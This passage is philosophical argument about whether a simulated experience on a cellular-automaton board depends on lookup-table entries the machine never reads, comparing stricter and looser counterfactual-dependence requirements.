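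Dependence in the run gives more believable results. The smell continues when the engineer switches off the silent cells, and ends when a recording starts controlling the lights. A problem arises when he erases entries from the whole-board table.

Suppose he again keeps only the entries for the flat and upright blinkers. A change to any one of the 25 lights, however far away, would then have stopped the machine and prevented the birth above the centre. The birth still depends on the lights, so this machine meets the requirement. For the coffee board, this means the woman smells the coffee if the machine checks each board against its list before showing the next frame, but not if it skips the check, as in playback. It's hard to believe that such a simple check could determine whether she smells the coffee.

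We could exclude this machine by requiring the birth to depend on the same cells as it does under the rule, which are the eight neighbours and no others. The complete table meets this requirement and the stripped one doesn't, but they differ only in entries that the machine never reads. If the engineer keeps the 52 entries needed for the but-for tests, changing any single cell still has the effect it should. If he then erases 50 of them, the birth depends on every cell on the board. Under the stricter requirement, erasing those 50 unread entries could end the experience, which brings back the kind of dependence on unused possibilities that St Jules wanted to avoid. The requirement also counts against the board with 20 cells switched off, where the birth depends on three neighbours instead of eight.

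The looser requirement seems preferable, even though the machine that checks its list meets it. That machine checks the list at every step, so the present board actually helps produce the next one, whereas the 50 unread entries do nothing during the run.
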